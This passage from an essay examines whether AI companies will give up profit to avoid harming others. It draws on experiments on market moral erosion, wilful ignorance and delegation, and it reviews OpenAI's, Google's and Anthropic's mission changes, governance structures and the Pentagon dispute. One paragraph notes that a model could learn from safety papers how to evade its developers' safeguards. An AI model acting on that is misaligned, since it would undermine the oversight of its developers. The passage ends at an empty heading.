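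People in this experiment were much more willing to give up money that would have been theirs than money belonging to shareholders. This is a reason to doubt that kind founders will build companies that act kindly. Once a company has outside investors, a founder who sincerely cares about strangers may still conclude that acting on this concern would wrong the people who invested their savings.

The partners may have made themselves look better than they were. When Rose asked how most other partners would vote, only 8 of the 17 expected them to control the toxin, and people often reveal their own leanings when they predict what others will do. The sample was tiny, nobody's money was at risk, and the participants may have thought the law was stricter than it is. Still, a gap of 2 against 14 is too large to be explained by chance, and it appeared among people who do this job.

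One director decided differently from the others in both cases. He accepted that he had a duty to shareholders, but thought the profit estimates were probably wrong because they left out the long-term cost of harming people. He was also the only participant who was a social responsibility officer. Rose thought the director was looking for a way to do the decent thing without risking a lawsuit. His official duty to the public may have made that easier, but one director is too small a sample to show that it did.

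### Whether trading wears down concern for others

Armstrong and Rose asked people to imagine harm, whereas Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, showed students a video of mice suffocating in gas and then offered them real money to let a real mouse die. Of the 124 people who decided alone, 46 percent accepted €10 or less, as Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reported. In a second version, a seller who held the mouse bargained with a buyer over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Seventy-two percent of these sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. When seven buyers faced nine sellers, the share willing to trade was 76 percent and the average price fell to €5.10, according to The Local's *Mice games reveal why we sell out our morals* (2013). Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

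The economists Breyer and Weimann (2013) soon argued in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* that the results should be read in exactly the opposite way. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would be killed unless a participant saved them, so taking the money meant declining to rescue one. A falling price is also weak evidence of moral decline, because competition among sellers can lower prices even if nobody's values change.

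The most damaging criticism was that people in the individual version decided only once, while traders had ten rounds in which they could give in. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of repetition from that of the market by running both versions once and ten times, with 666 students in Zurich. Participants could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they took the money, the experimenters would not give 60 francs to a charity for a leprosy patient's operation in India. Nearly everyone in a separate group expected others to call taking the money inappropriate.

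Repeating the decision, rather than trading in a market, raised the share of people willing to take 10 francs or less. In a single decision, 41 percent of people outside the market and 42 percent of traders were willing to do so. Over ten rounds, 69 percent of people outside the market and 75 percent of traders were willing at least once, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The participants' average behaviour hardly changed from the first round to the last, so they did not become steadily greedier. But about 60 percent of those deciding outside the market kept changing the price they would accept, holding to a higher standard in some rounds than in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may have felt entitled to a lapse after doing the right thing once, or that a lapse may have felt acceptable because they could make up for it later. Only one of the ten rounds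 counted, so people may also have taken each less seriously.

An AI company deciding whether to sell to police forces faces something like the repeated version. It may turn down nine governments and then sell to the tenth after a bad quarter, and the nine refusals don't help dissidents in the tenth country. A company that drops the whole line of business faces the temptation only once, as long as it doesn't reconsider whenever a customer calls.

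In all of these experiments, some people refused the money. In the single decision outside the market, 38 percent of the Zurich participants turned down every offer, including one that gave them the full 20 francs. If they were thinking of the 60 francs that the patient would lose, they valued a stranger's franc at least a third as much as their own, well above what the office software company needed in its easiest case. In Falk and Szech's experiment, according to a passage from their article quoted in *Markets Tempt*, 27 percent of people deciding alone would not let the mouse die even for €50, and more than a fifth of traders never made a deal.

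### When somebody else would take the money

In the mouse market, a seller who refused to trade usually saved a mouse. AI companies often expect a refusal to achieve much less, because a rival would take the business. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, built markets in which a rival would indeed take it. Five buyers and five sellers traded for small profits, and every trade cancelled a donation of about €1.50 for measles vaccines. In a practice round without the charity, the traders made every possible trade, so any trades they later refused reflected concern for the children who would miss the vaccine.

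In one version each person could trade only once. In another each could trade three times, but nobody could take over a trade that somebody else had declined. In the last version anyone could make all 15 trades, so others could replace anyone who held back. The profit shrank as trading went on, until buyer and seller had only 20 cents to share. In the first version, 16 percent of people tried to make trades that yielded tiny gains, compared with 32 percent in the second and 83 percent in the last. People in the last version traded about as much as if they had not cared about the vaccines at all.

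In Polborn's model, the most reckless developer draws the others into danger. Ziegler and colleagues looked for a similar effect by filling some markets only with people whose concern for the charity, measured beforehand, was near the average. The vaccines fared no better in those markets, so it did not take an unusually selfish trader to start the trading. People also traded more when they thought others were about to trade. To test whether this belief caused the trading, Ziegler and colleagues showed some participants an earlier session with many active traders and others a session with few. Those who saw the busier session traded more.

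This is not necessarily hypocrisy, since refusing to trade saves few vaccines when others are ready to cancel the donation. But participants rated trading as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, even though most no longer refused to trade in the one where others could replace them.

Other experiments give more hope that a shared standard can hold. In a 2015 talk, *Social Norms and the Replacement Logic*, Bartling described early results in which people judged their own conduct and ignored whether someone else would do the same thing when a clear social norm condemned the act. In the first full version of the work, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Bartling and Özdemir reported that people used the excuse that someone else would do it anyway only where no such norm existed. The published article was more cautious. In it, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) wrote only that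 their data were "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. A norm may work better when a person faces a single, plain choice than in a busy market where everybody can see others breaking it. If so, the kind of choice an AI company faces matters. A request to build a system that identifies protesters for a secret police force looks like a plain choice, and most people already have a strong view about it. Selling office software that puts clerks out of work looks like ordinary business in a crowded market. Few people think it is wrong to sell a labour-saving product, so few would resist the replacement argument there, even if the total harm were larger.

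Replacement can also increase total harm whether or not people expect it. In a doctoral dissertation on support for carbon pricing, Holzmann (2026) tested a situation in which another consumer could take up whatever someone declined to consume. Total harm rose, apparently because others did step in, with little sign that expecting to be replaced had made people more willing to cause harm.

### Choosing not to know

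The people in these markets knew what each trade would cost the charity. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment that let people avoid learning whether their choice would hurt someone. One participant chose between receiving $6 and $5. Taking the extra dollar might leave another person with $1 instead of $5, or it might benefit that person, and the chooser could click a button to learn which, for free. Most people gave up the dollar when they knew that taking it would hurt someone. When people had to click to find out, many took the $6 without clicking.

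Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by Choice*, combined the later experiments of this type, which covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40 percent of people avoided free information about how their choice would affect someone else, while 60 percent chose to see it. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when everybody received it automatically. These combined results are much firmer evidence than any single experiment can offer.

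Finding out whether a product will harm people usually costs an AI company money. Estimating how many people a new product would put out of work, for example, takes months and requires economists, and the estimate may later be used against the company in a lawsuit. A company can therefore stay ignorant without anybody deciding to. Uncertainty that no one can remove can also serve as an excuse. Ziegler and colleagues cite work by the economist Christine Exley, who found that people treat doubt about whether a charity will do any good as a reason to keep their money. There is a lot of doubt about the effects of AI, and much of it is reasonable, so it is hard to tell when someone is using it as an excuse.

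Scolding people may not make them more willing to learn about the harm they cause. Ziegler and colleagues also mention an experiment in which messages about social norms did not reduce the demand for ignorance. Vu has suggested that heavy moral language can backfire, because it threatens people's good opinion of themselves and gives them more reason to avoid finding out. She recommends making the ethical option the default instead. At an AI company, that could mean not shipping a product until someone has written down who it might harm, so that staying ignorant would require a deliberate exemption.

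People may feel more obliged to someone who has done them a favour. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (2010) gave participants an excuse for not returning a favour. Similar excuses had sharply reduced simple giving in earlier work, but the paper did not find the expected drop in returned favours. But in Regner (2016), between 38 and 45 percent of participants who had an excuse behaved selfishly towards someone who had trusted them with money, compared with only 6 percent of those without one. Even if gratitude does restrain people, it would protect a company's early customers and investors better than villagers put at risk by its targeting software, who have never done the developers a favour.

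### Leaving the decision to an agent

People can also distance themselves from a harm by having someone else carry it out. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber tested this in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010). Some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a stranger, and others hired an agent to decide for them. The strangers received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. The agents wanted to be hired, and the people hiring could switch to one who shared less, so they could get a selfish decision without asking for it.

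The person who carries out the harm may feel no more responsible. Armstrong reviewed Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an official-looking researcher told people to give a stranger what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. Few gave severe shocks when they could set the level themselves, but most did when instructed to. People obeyed less when the victim was closer. Nearly everyone went to the maximum when the victim gave no reaction, but about a third stopped when they could hear cries, and two-thirds stopped when the victim was in the same room.

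The directors of an AI company can hire a chief executive known for fast growth and delegate the choice of customers to him. The company also acts as an agent for those customers. When a bank uses the company's software to close a call centre, the company can say that the bank dismissed the staff, and the bank can say that technology made the jobs obsolete. Unlike Milgram's participants, the engineers will probably never hear from the people who lose their jobs.

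### How far the results apply to AI companies

None of these people stood to gain or lose much. A student who gives up 20 francs for a stranger's operation might not give up a fortune in shares to save ten million strangers' jobs. The harm would also be far greater, but the concern of the officials Toma and Bell studied did not rise in proportion to the number of people affected. A founder is likely to notice each extra billion dollars of profit more than each extra million people harmed, so people may well be less generous at this scale than they were in the laboratory.

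In most of the experiments, the harm was also certain and brought no benefit to anyone else. Panalba was no better than its substitutes, and killing the mice did not help any patients. AI developers can usually point to people their product would help, which gives them a reason, or an excuse, to proceed that Armstrong's boards lacked.

In some ways, AI developers are better placed to show restraint than the participants in these experiments. Armstrong's boards had 45 minutes and the Zurich traders had three minutes a round, but developers have months to change their minds and can consult people who disagree with them. Most laboratory participants also decided anonymously, whereas an engineer who builds a surveillance system may have to explain it to colleagues, reporters or family.

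AI developers also choose where to work, whereas researchers assign laboratory participants to roles at random to see how the role affects them. In an industry, people who would refuse to build a product can leave, and people who don't mind can take their place. Even if more than a fifth of traders would refuse to sell a mouse's life at any price offered, a company that sold mouse lives would soon employ very few such people.

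## Mission statements, safety promises and who can enforce them

The directors in Rose's experiment regretted the harm they voted for and blamed their duty to shareholders. A company can give its directors a different duty by writing a wider purpose into its founding documents. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's legal purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, as Popular AI reported in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Such statements are easy to publish, and they restrain a company only if someone later turns down money, speed or power because of them.

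### How a written purpose could change a decision

A company that advertises a benevolent mission may attract and keep people who would refuse to build a harmful product. These employees may object when a contract conflicts with that mission, but they may also decide that the company has to beat its competitors to achieve it. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff sided with him against the body that was supposed to guard the mission.

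A written promise also gives critics a standard to cite. Someone who objects to a surveillance contract must normally persuade people that such contracts are wrong. If the company has promised not to sign them, the critic only has to show that the company broke its word, which reporters and employees can judge for themselves. This works best when the promise is precise and its conduct is visible.

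Finally, founders can use a promise to bind later leaders, including themselves. A laboratory with nothing to sell gives up little by promising to stay out of weapons work, but ten years later it may have a government customer. A promise could also help companies that would each hold back if they expected the others to, but only if rivals believe it, and they have little reason to believe a promise that the company can delete.

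### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory. It declared that its primary duty was to humanity and promised to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. OpenAI was also concerned that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The two sides would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

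This clause reverses the replacement argument. If a careful rival would build the system anyway, the public loses very little when a company steps aside, because it still gets the benefits and one fewer competitor is racing. A company that cared more about the outcome than about who profited from it should find the offer easy to make. The weakness was that OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it had come to building the system, so no rival could claim the promised help.

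OpenAI's tax filings record a separate series of changes. American charities describe their mission each year to the Internal Revenue Service, which can use the description to judge whether they should keep their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the filings for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Safety | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
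| 2021 | OpenAI will itself develop and deploy safe AI | Same words |
| 2022–2023 | As in 2021, and its AI "safely benefits humanity" | Same words |
| 2024 | No mention | No mention |

Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, took the last change to OpenAI's mission statement as a sign that the company now ranks profit above safety. Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its words and approach had changed "to serve the same goal—benefiting humanity."

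The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI had used the word in that sentence only since 2022 and the replacement closely follows a sentence in the 2018 Charter. The removal of the promise to be unconstrained by a need for financial return is more informative. The filing came out in November 2025, a month after OpenAI had reorganised so that investors could own ordinary shares in it, and the company could no longer have made that promise credibly. In this case the mission did not restrain OpenAI's plans, and the company rewrote it to fit them.

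*Our principles* (Altman, April 2026) sets out five new principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) points out that the promise to stop competing is missing. Instead, OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety or societal problems before proceeding. This could still lead to a pause, but it does not specify what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to helping a competitor.

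Altman promised in the same document to be open about when, how and why the company's principles change, yet he gave no reason for leaving out the clause, though the principles suggest one. He wrote that power over superintelligence could end up with a few companies or be spread among many people, and that spreading it would be much better. Desmarais also quotes a blog post from that month in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so that nobody has the ring. Someone who believes this might reasonably hesitate to help a single rival finish first, but the belief is also convenient for a company that wants to keep competing.

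A mission can justify expansion as easily as restraint. Altman attributes OpenAI's enormous purchases of computing power to a belief in universal prosperity, though he admits they look odd given its revenue. He argues that for prosperity to be widely shared, governments may need to consider new economic models and somebody needs to build huge amounts of AI infrastructure. OpenAI is eager to build that infrastructure, but the people who lose their jobs would have to rely on governments.

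### Google's weapons pledge and Anthropic's promise to pause

Google published AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The company listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

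In February 2025 Google replaced its list of forbidden AI uses with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. In a company blog post, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that AI had become a widely used general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it amid growing geopolitical tension. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security.

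A sincere altruist could have made that argument. If a democracy's soldiers will use targeting software anyway, better software might help them kill fewer bystanders and avoid losing to a crueller army. But in 2018 Google had promised to stay out of weapons work altogether, even where its help might do more good than harm. That promise was useful because employees and critics could check it more easily than they can check whether a particular sale respects widely accepted principles, especially if the contract is secret.

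Anthropic's most important promise was the pledge to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped that pledge in February 2026 because it did not want to hold back alone, so it was no longer bound by it when it delayed training its next model that November.

In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief scientist, objects that Anthropic's policy always focused on possible future catastrophes rather than on harm that its technology could already do. People have used its chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and to steal data from the Mexican government. A pause commitment aimed at catastrophe mostly covers dangers that developers would share, so Anthropic could have kept it and still sold software that put millions of bookkeepers out of work. Google's abandoned list was more directly useful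 to outsiders, because it protected people whom weapons and surveillance would target.

### Scoring companies on promises to the White House

AI companies have also made promises jointly. In 2023 seven companies, and later eight more, agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, including testing models before release and securing them against theft. Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024.

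The commitments were too vague to score as written, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched the company's own published documents. A company scored 1 if the documents showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if not.

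OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for developers of the most advanced AI. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average in that category was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

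A score of 0 does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some signatories mostly used other companies' models and had few weights of their own to guard. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date. Wang and colleagues still consider it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, since the promises were public and the companies control what they publish.

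High scores can also mislead. A company may have tested its models for dangerous abilities long before it promised to, and the researchers could not tell what signatories would have done without the commitments. More importantly for outsiders, none of the 30 indicators measures whether a company gave up a sale or a product. The indicator closest to unemployment is about helping students and workers prosper from AI. A company could score 100 percent without giving up any revenue, speed or power to avoid harming others.

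### Whether outsiders should ask for firm promises

Rohin Shah, whose early optimism relied on developers' self-preservation, now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, the transcript of an interview recorded in December 2025, he argues against pressing companies for firm commitments, though he stresses that he does not speak for Google. He defines a commitment as a statement that the company will take a certain action and will not change its mind.

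His first reason is that expert advice changes as research progresses. A few years ago, many safety researchers wanted to train AI on more papers about AI safety so that it could help with their work. Many now prefer to filter those papers out, because a model could learn from them how a malicious AI behaves or how to evade the safeguards its developers are planning. A company that had bound itself to the earlier advice would now be doing the opposite of what many experts recommend. Altman makes a similar point in his principles, where he says OpenAI's past worry about releasing its GPT-2 model was misplaced.

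Shah's other reason is that the commitments do not bind anyone, since a company can escape one by publishing a new policy. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy was full of the word "commit", he notes, and later versions softened it. He approves of the change because he thinks the strong language was a mistake. The host, Robert Wiblin, added in a note to the recording that the third version, which came out after the interview, mostly dropped the term.

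The argument from changing research applies best to promises about methods. New evidence can change which papers a developer should train a model on, but a discovery about neural networks is unlikely to settle whether the developer should help a secret police force identify protesters. Google cited competition and geopolitics when it dropped its weapons pledge, and those are the pressures that people want a promise to withstand. A promise to pause is a mixed case, because it depends on technical judgements about when a model is dangerous, but developers also have to honour it despite the temptation to keep up with rivals.

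In the interview, Wiblin gave Shah other reasons for companies to make commitments. Commitments can protect a company against its own future temptations, help rivals coordinate, and give outsiders something definite to campaign for, since nobody can hold a company to a promise to do whatever turns out to be right. Shah answered mainly that commitments would not work. He recommends giving independent auditors enough access to judge a company's practices in detail and publish what they find, even if the company removes some passages. He also praises AI Lab Watch, a scorecard run by Zach Stein-Perlman alone, who reads companies' safety documents line by line.

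Shah trusts what Google says about safety more than what Anthropic or OpenAI says, because Google is "very paranoid" about promising anything. Its first safety framework for advanced models did not contain the word "commit", and he thinks this gave the public a more accurate idea of what the company would do. Google's current caution may well make its statements more reliable, but its earlier weapons pledge was a firm promise and lasted less than seven years.

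He also advises people who worry about AI to think of the companies as "apathetic" rather than as adversaries. In his experience the companies do care about safety. But Google's model, Gemini, must satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, such as speaking many languages and answering quickly, and a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make something else worse, so a company can make only a few safety changes at a time. He thinks outsiders will achieve more if they specify exactly what they want and show that it will not damage anything else the company needs.

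That is good advice for improvements that cost little money. An engineer who knows how to make a model refuse requests for suicide notes without slowing it down is dealing with a busy organisation, and a clear proposal may be enough. Persuading a company not to sell software that replaces clerks is harder, because the company made the software to sell it. Better design cannot remove the conflict between the clerks' interests and the company's revenue. The company might behave much like an adversary even if everyone in it wished the clerks well.

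### Who can take a company to court

The law can make a mission harder to abandon. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Both are registered in Delaware, where directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This covers more people than Armstrong's widest instruction to his imaginary drug company boards, which left out society in general. For example, the directors must consider the interests of a bookkeeper abroad who loses her job to their company's software.

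Under Delaware law, members of the public cannot sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders, because directors owe them no duty on account of those interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and those suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2 percent. Even then, a court will uphold a decision by informed directors with no personal stake in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of it.

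The threshold has very different effects at the two companies. When Ebrahim wrote in early 2026, investors valued OpenAI at more than $500 billion and it had no publicly traded shares, so shareholders would have needed to own at least $10 billion of its stock between them to sue. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 and the company is now worth over $1 trillion, but a campaign group could qualify to sue by buying $2 million of its shares. The group would still have to show that a decision was beyond all reason, which is hard.

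The law therefore mainly gives directors permission. A director who wants to refuse a contract with a secret police force no longer has to put shareholders first. Rose's participants were far more willing to control the toxin when they were free of that duty, so the permission may matter a good deal. But it does not make a director who is indifferent to dissidents refuse the contract. Ebrahim notes that the board decides for itself how to weigh the interests and what to report about the harm the company does.

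### The foundation that oversees OpenAI

The nonprofit that founded OpenAI is a further safeguard. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, capping Microsoft's possible profit at 100 times its initial investment and giving Microsoft no seat on the board. In late 2024 investors put in another $6.6 billion on the condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI turned into a more conventional business. These investors were counterparties, people and firms that do business with OpenAI and can change their terms, and they pushed it to loosen a structure meant to protect outsiders.

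The change took effect in October 2025 under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26 percent of the business. Microsoft owns 27 percent, and employees and other investors own the rest. The foundation still appoints every director of the business, so Ebrahim overstates the loss in arguing that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control. A committee of the foundation's board also has authority over safety, which could include halting a release. On questions of safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only the mission.

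Ebrahim objects more strongly to who holds these powers. When he wrote, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. He adds that it will be hard to hold either board to account for safety, since the mission no longer mentions it. He would have preferred something like the 1992 conversion of Health Net, a Californian health insurer. Regulators required the nonprofit to transfer 80 percent of the new company's equity to a separate health foundation, which then had majority control.

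When a harm would spare OpenAI's owners, much depends on how the boards interpret "safety and security". The rule that excludes financial considerations would clearly apply to a model that helped terrorists make a virus. It might not apply to a model that put a million people out of work, since most businesses would regard that as an economic effect of a product that works as intended. The directors could then weigh profit as usual.

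### Anthropic's trust and its founders' votes

Anthropic has divided control between its founders and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described the arrangement from the company's October 2026 filing for an initial public offering (IPO). The trust holds one special share that lets it elect a majority of the board. The share has no economic rights, so its value does not rise with profits. At the time of the filing, the trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, and a fifth seat was empty.

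The seven founders jointly control another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders hold the remaining 49.9 percent, and Anthropic warned them that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If no majority of the founders can agree, their share follows the public vote. The founders' share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

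This protects the company's mission from shareholders who might demand faster growth. It also means that people other than investors choose most of the board, and in Armstrong's experiment, boards that included representatives of other groups behaved much better. But as Popular AI explains, the filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. They can appoint directors who would object to a contract, but they cannot cancel it themselves.

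The founders can also dissolve the trust, but only if all seven agree and a majority of the shareholders' votes support it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for more tests, founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their power. This would be difficult because any one founder could prevent the trust's dissolution by siding with the trustees.

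Employees have a lot to lose from a delay. Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, and non-founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading. Tallarita expects that when the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, its share price will fall and investors will apply pressure in response. Shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares, which lowers the value of everyone's stake.

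### What happens when the profits go to charity

Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. NPR put each founder's stake at more than $20 billion after the IPO, so a founder who kept the pledge would give away at least $16 billion and still have about $4 billion. They would lose no votes by keeping the pledge. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 percent and still have a say over the controlling share.

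A pledge like this reduces what a founder personally gains from a harmful product, but it also creates people who will benefit from the founder's wealth. In the decision rule set out earlier, the donation becomes part of B, the benefit that strangers would miss if the company held back. Leaving out reputation and other benefits, a founder who owned the whole company and would donate a share d of the gain should hold back if:

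a·(Δp·H − k·d·G) ≥ (1 − d)·G

Here k is the good that each donated dollar does for strangers, also measured in dollars. The other terms keep their meanings.

In the office software example, the founder stands to gain $1 billion, and holding back would avert $20 billion of expected harm. Without a pledge, the founder needs a weight of 0.05 to hold back. If the founder pledges 80 percent of the gain and thinks a donated dollar does a dollar's worth of good, the private gain falls to $200 million and a weight of about 0.01 is enough. The pledge makes a founder who cares only slightly about others much easier to restrain.

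If the founder instead believes that each donated dollar does $25 of good, the $800 million donation is worth $20 billion to strangers, which cancels the harm. No amount of concern for others would then stop the release. Someone might believe this because a dollar can do far more for a very poor family than for a rich one. The chair of Anthropic's trust is a former managing director of GiveWell, which searches for charities that do exceptional good with each dollar.

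The replacement argument makes the problem worse. If there is a 90% chance that rivals would release similar software anyway, holding back prevents only $2 billion of expected harm, and the rivals might keep the profit for themselves. The donation then outweighs the harm if each dollar does just $2.50 of good. So founders who intend to give their wealth away have an especially respectable reason to earn more of it, since they can consistently believe that the damage will happen regardless and that the good will happen only if the money comes to Anthropic.

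This calculation treats a dollar of harm and a dollar of charity as interchangeable, and many people would reject that. The clerks who lose their jobs may not be the people the founder's charity helps. Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, each of Anthropic's founders also owns only between 1 and 2 percent of the company, so most of any extra profit would go to investors and employees who have made no such pledge.

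OpenAI's foundation faces the same difficulty more directly. OpenAI has estimated the foundation's endowment at about $130 billion, and Altman promises to use its resources to help society deal with the risks of AI. If halting a release reduced that value by a tenth, the foundation would lose $13 billion that it could have spent on such work. It has the power to stop a dangerous product, but would have a charitable reason not to. Anthropic's trustees are better placed to be impartial about this, because their special share gives the trust no financial gain from the company's growth.

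Pledges and foundations do little to reduce the attraction of power. Anthropic's founders will keep control of their company however much money they donate. If an AI company were about to put its leaders beyond the reach of courts and voters, the leaders might be willing to give away all their money and still want to go ahead, especially if they trusted themselves to use the power well.

### The public case against Anthropic

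In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic for failing to meet its own professed standards. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which the center organised and published the day before the company's shares began trading, accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it considers dangerous and of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public. According to Constantin's (2026) summary in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the center charges that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while presenting that ability to investors as an advantage, weakened its scaling policy in February, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

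By November 24 the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, as Hiscott and Hendrycks reported in *AISN #86* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares of MIRI. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed, so the signatories evidently do not all agree that AI companies should slow down. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said they shared a fear of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

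Critics could hardly have written this about a company that had promised nothing. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are also racing, but say they singled out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. A public standard is supposed to invite such criticism, but this also rewards companies for promising less. An executive at another company might conclude that it is prudent to avoid the word "commit", as Google did in its first safety framework.

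Anthropic had defended itself against a similar charge in September, after a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives. A spokesperson told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and to its scaling policy, from which it had removed the pause commitment seven months earlier.

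The day after the statement appeared, Amodei spoke at the Nasdaq stock exchange about the worry that public investors would change Anthropic, though NPR did not present his remarks as a reply to the center. He said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and would "not bend to either business nor political pressure". The IPO raised a record $81.3 billion. Amodei's promise is broader than the one Anthropic dropped in February, but he named no threshold and no outside judge. If the company's managers and its critics disagree about whether he has kept it, a board of seven will decide, and the trust appoints four of its members.

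## Cases in which AI companies gave something up

Amodei gave up nothing by making his promise at the Nasdaq. Better evidence comes from occasions when a company gave up revenue, speed or power to avoid harming others. AI companies made several decisions in 2026 that look like this. The strength of this evidence depends on what each company lost, whether the people it protected were outsiders, and whether a purely selfish company would have done the same.

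### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses", according to the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human.

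On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the whole government and everyone affiliated with his department. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply. Two days later, Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation in March was narrower and excluded Anthropic from contracts that involve national security systems.

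Anthropic therefore knew what it was threatened with before it refused, which makes its refusal better evidence of its motives than a decision whose harm to the company became clear only later. But it may have doubted that it would suffer the full consequences. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Semafor's *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reported that legal scholars also expected Anthropic to win in court. Even after the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

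### What the refusal cost

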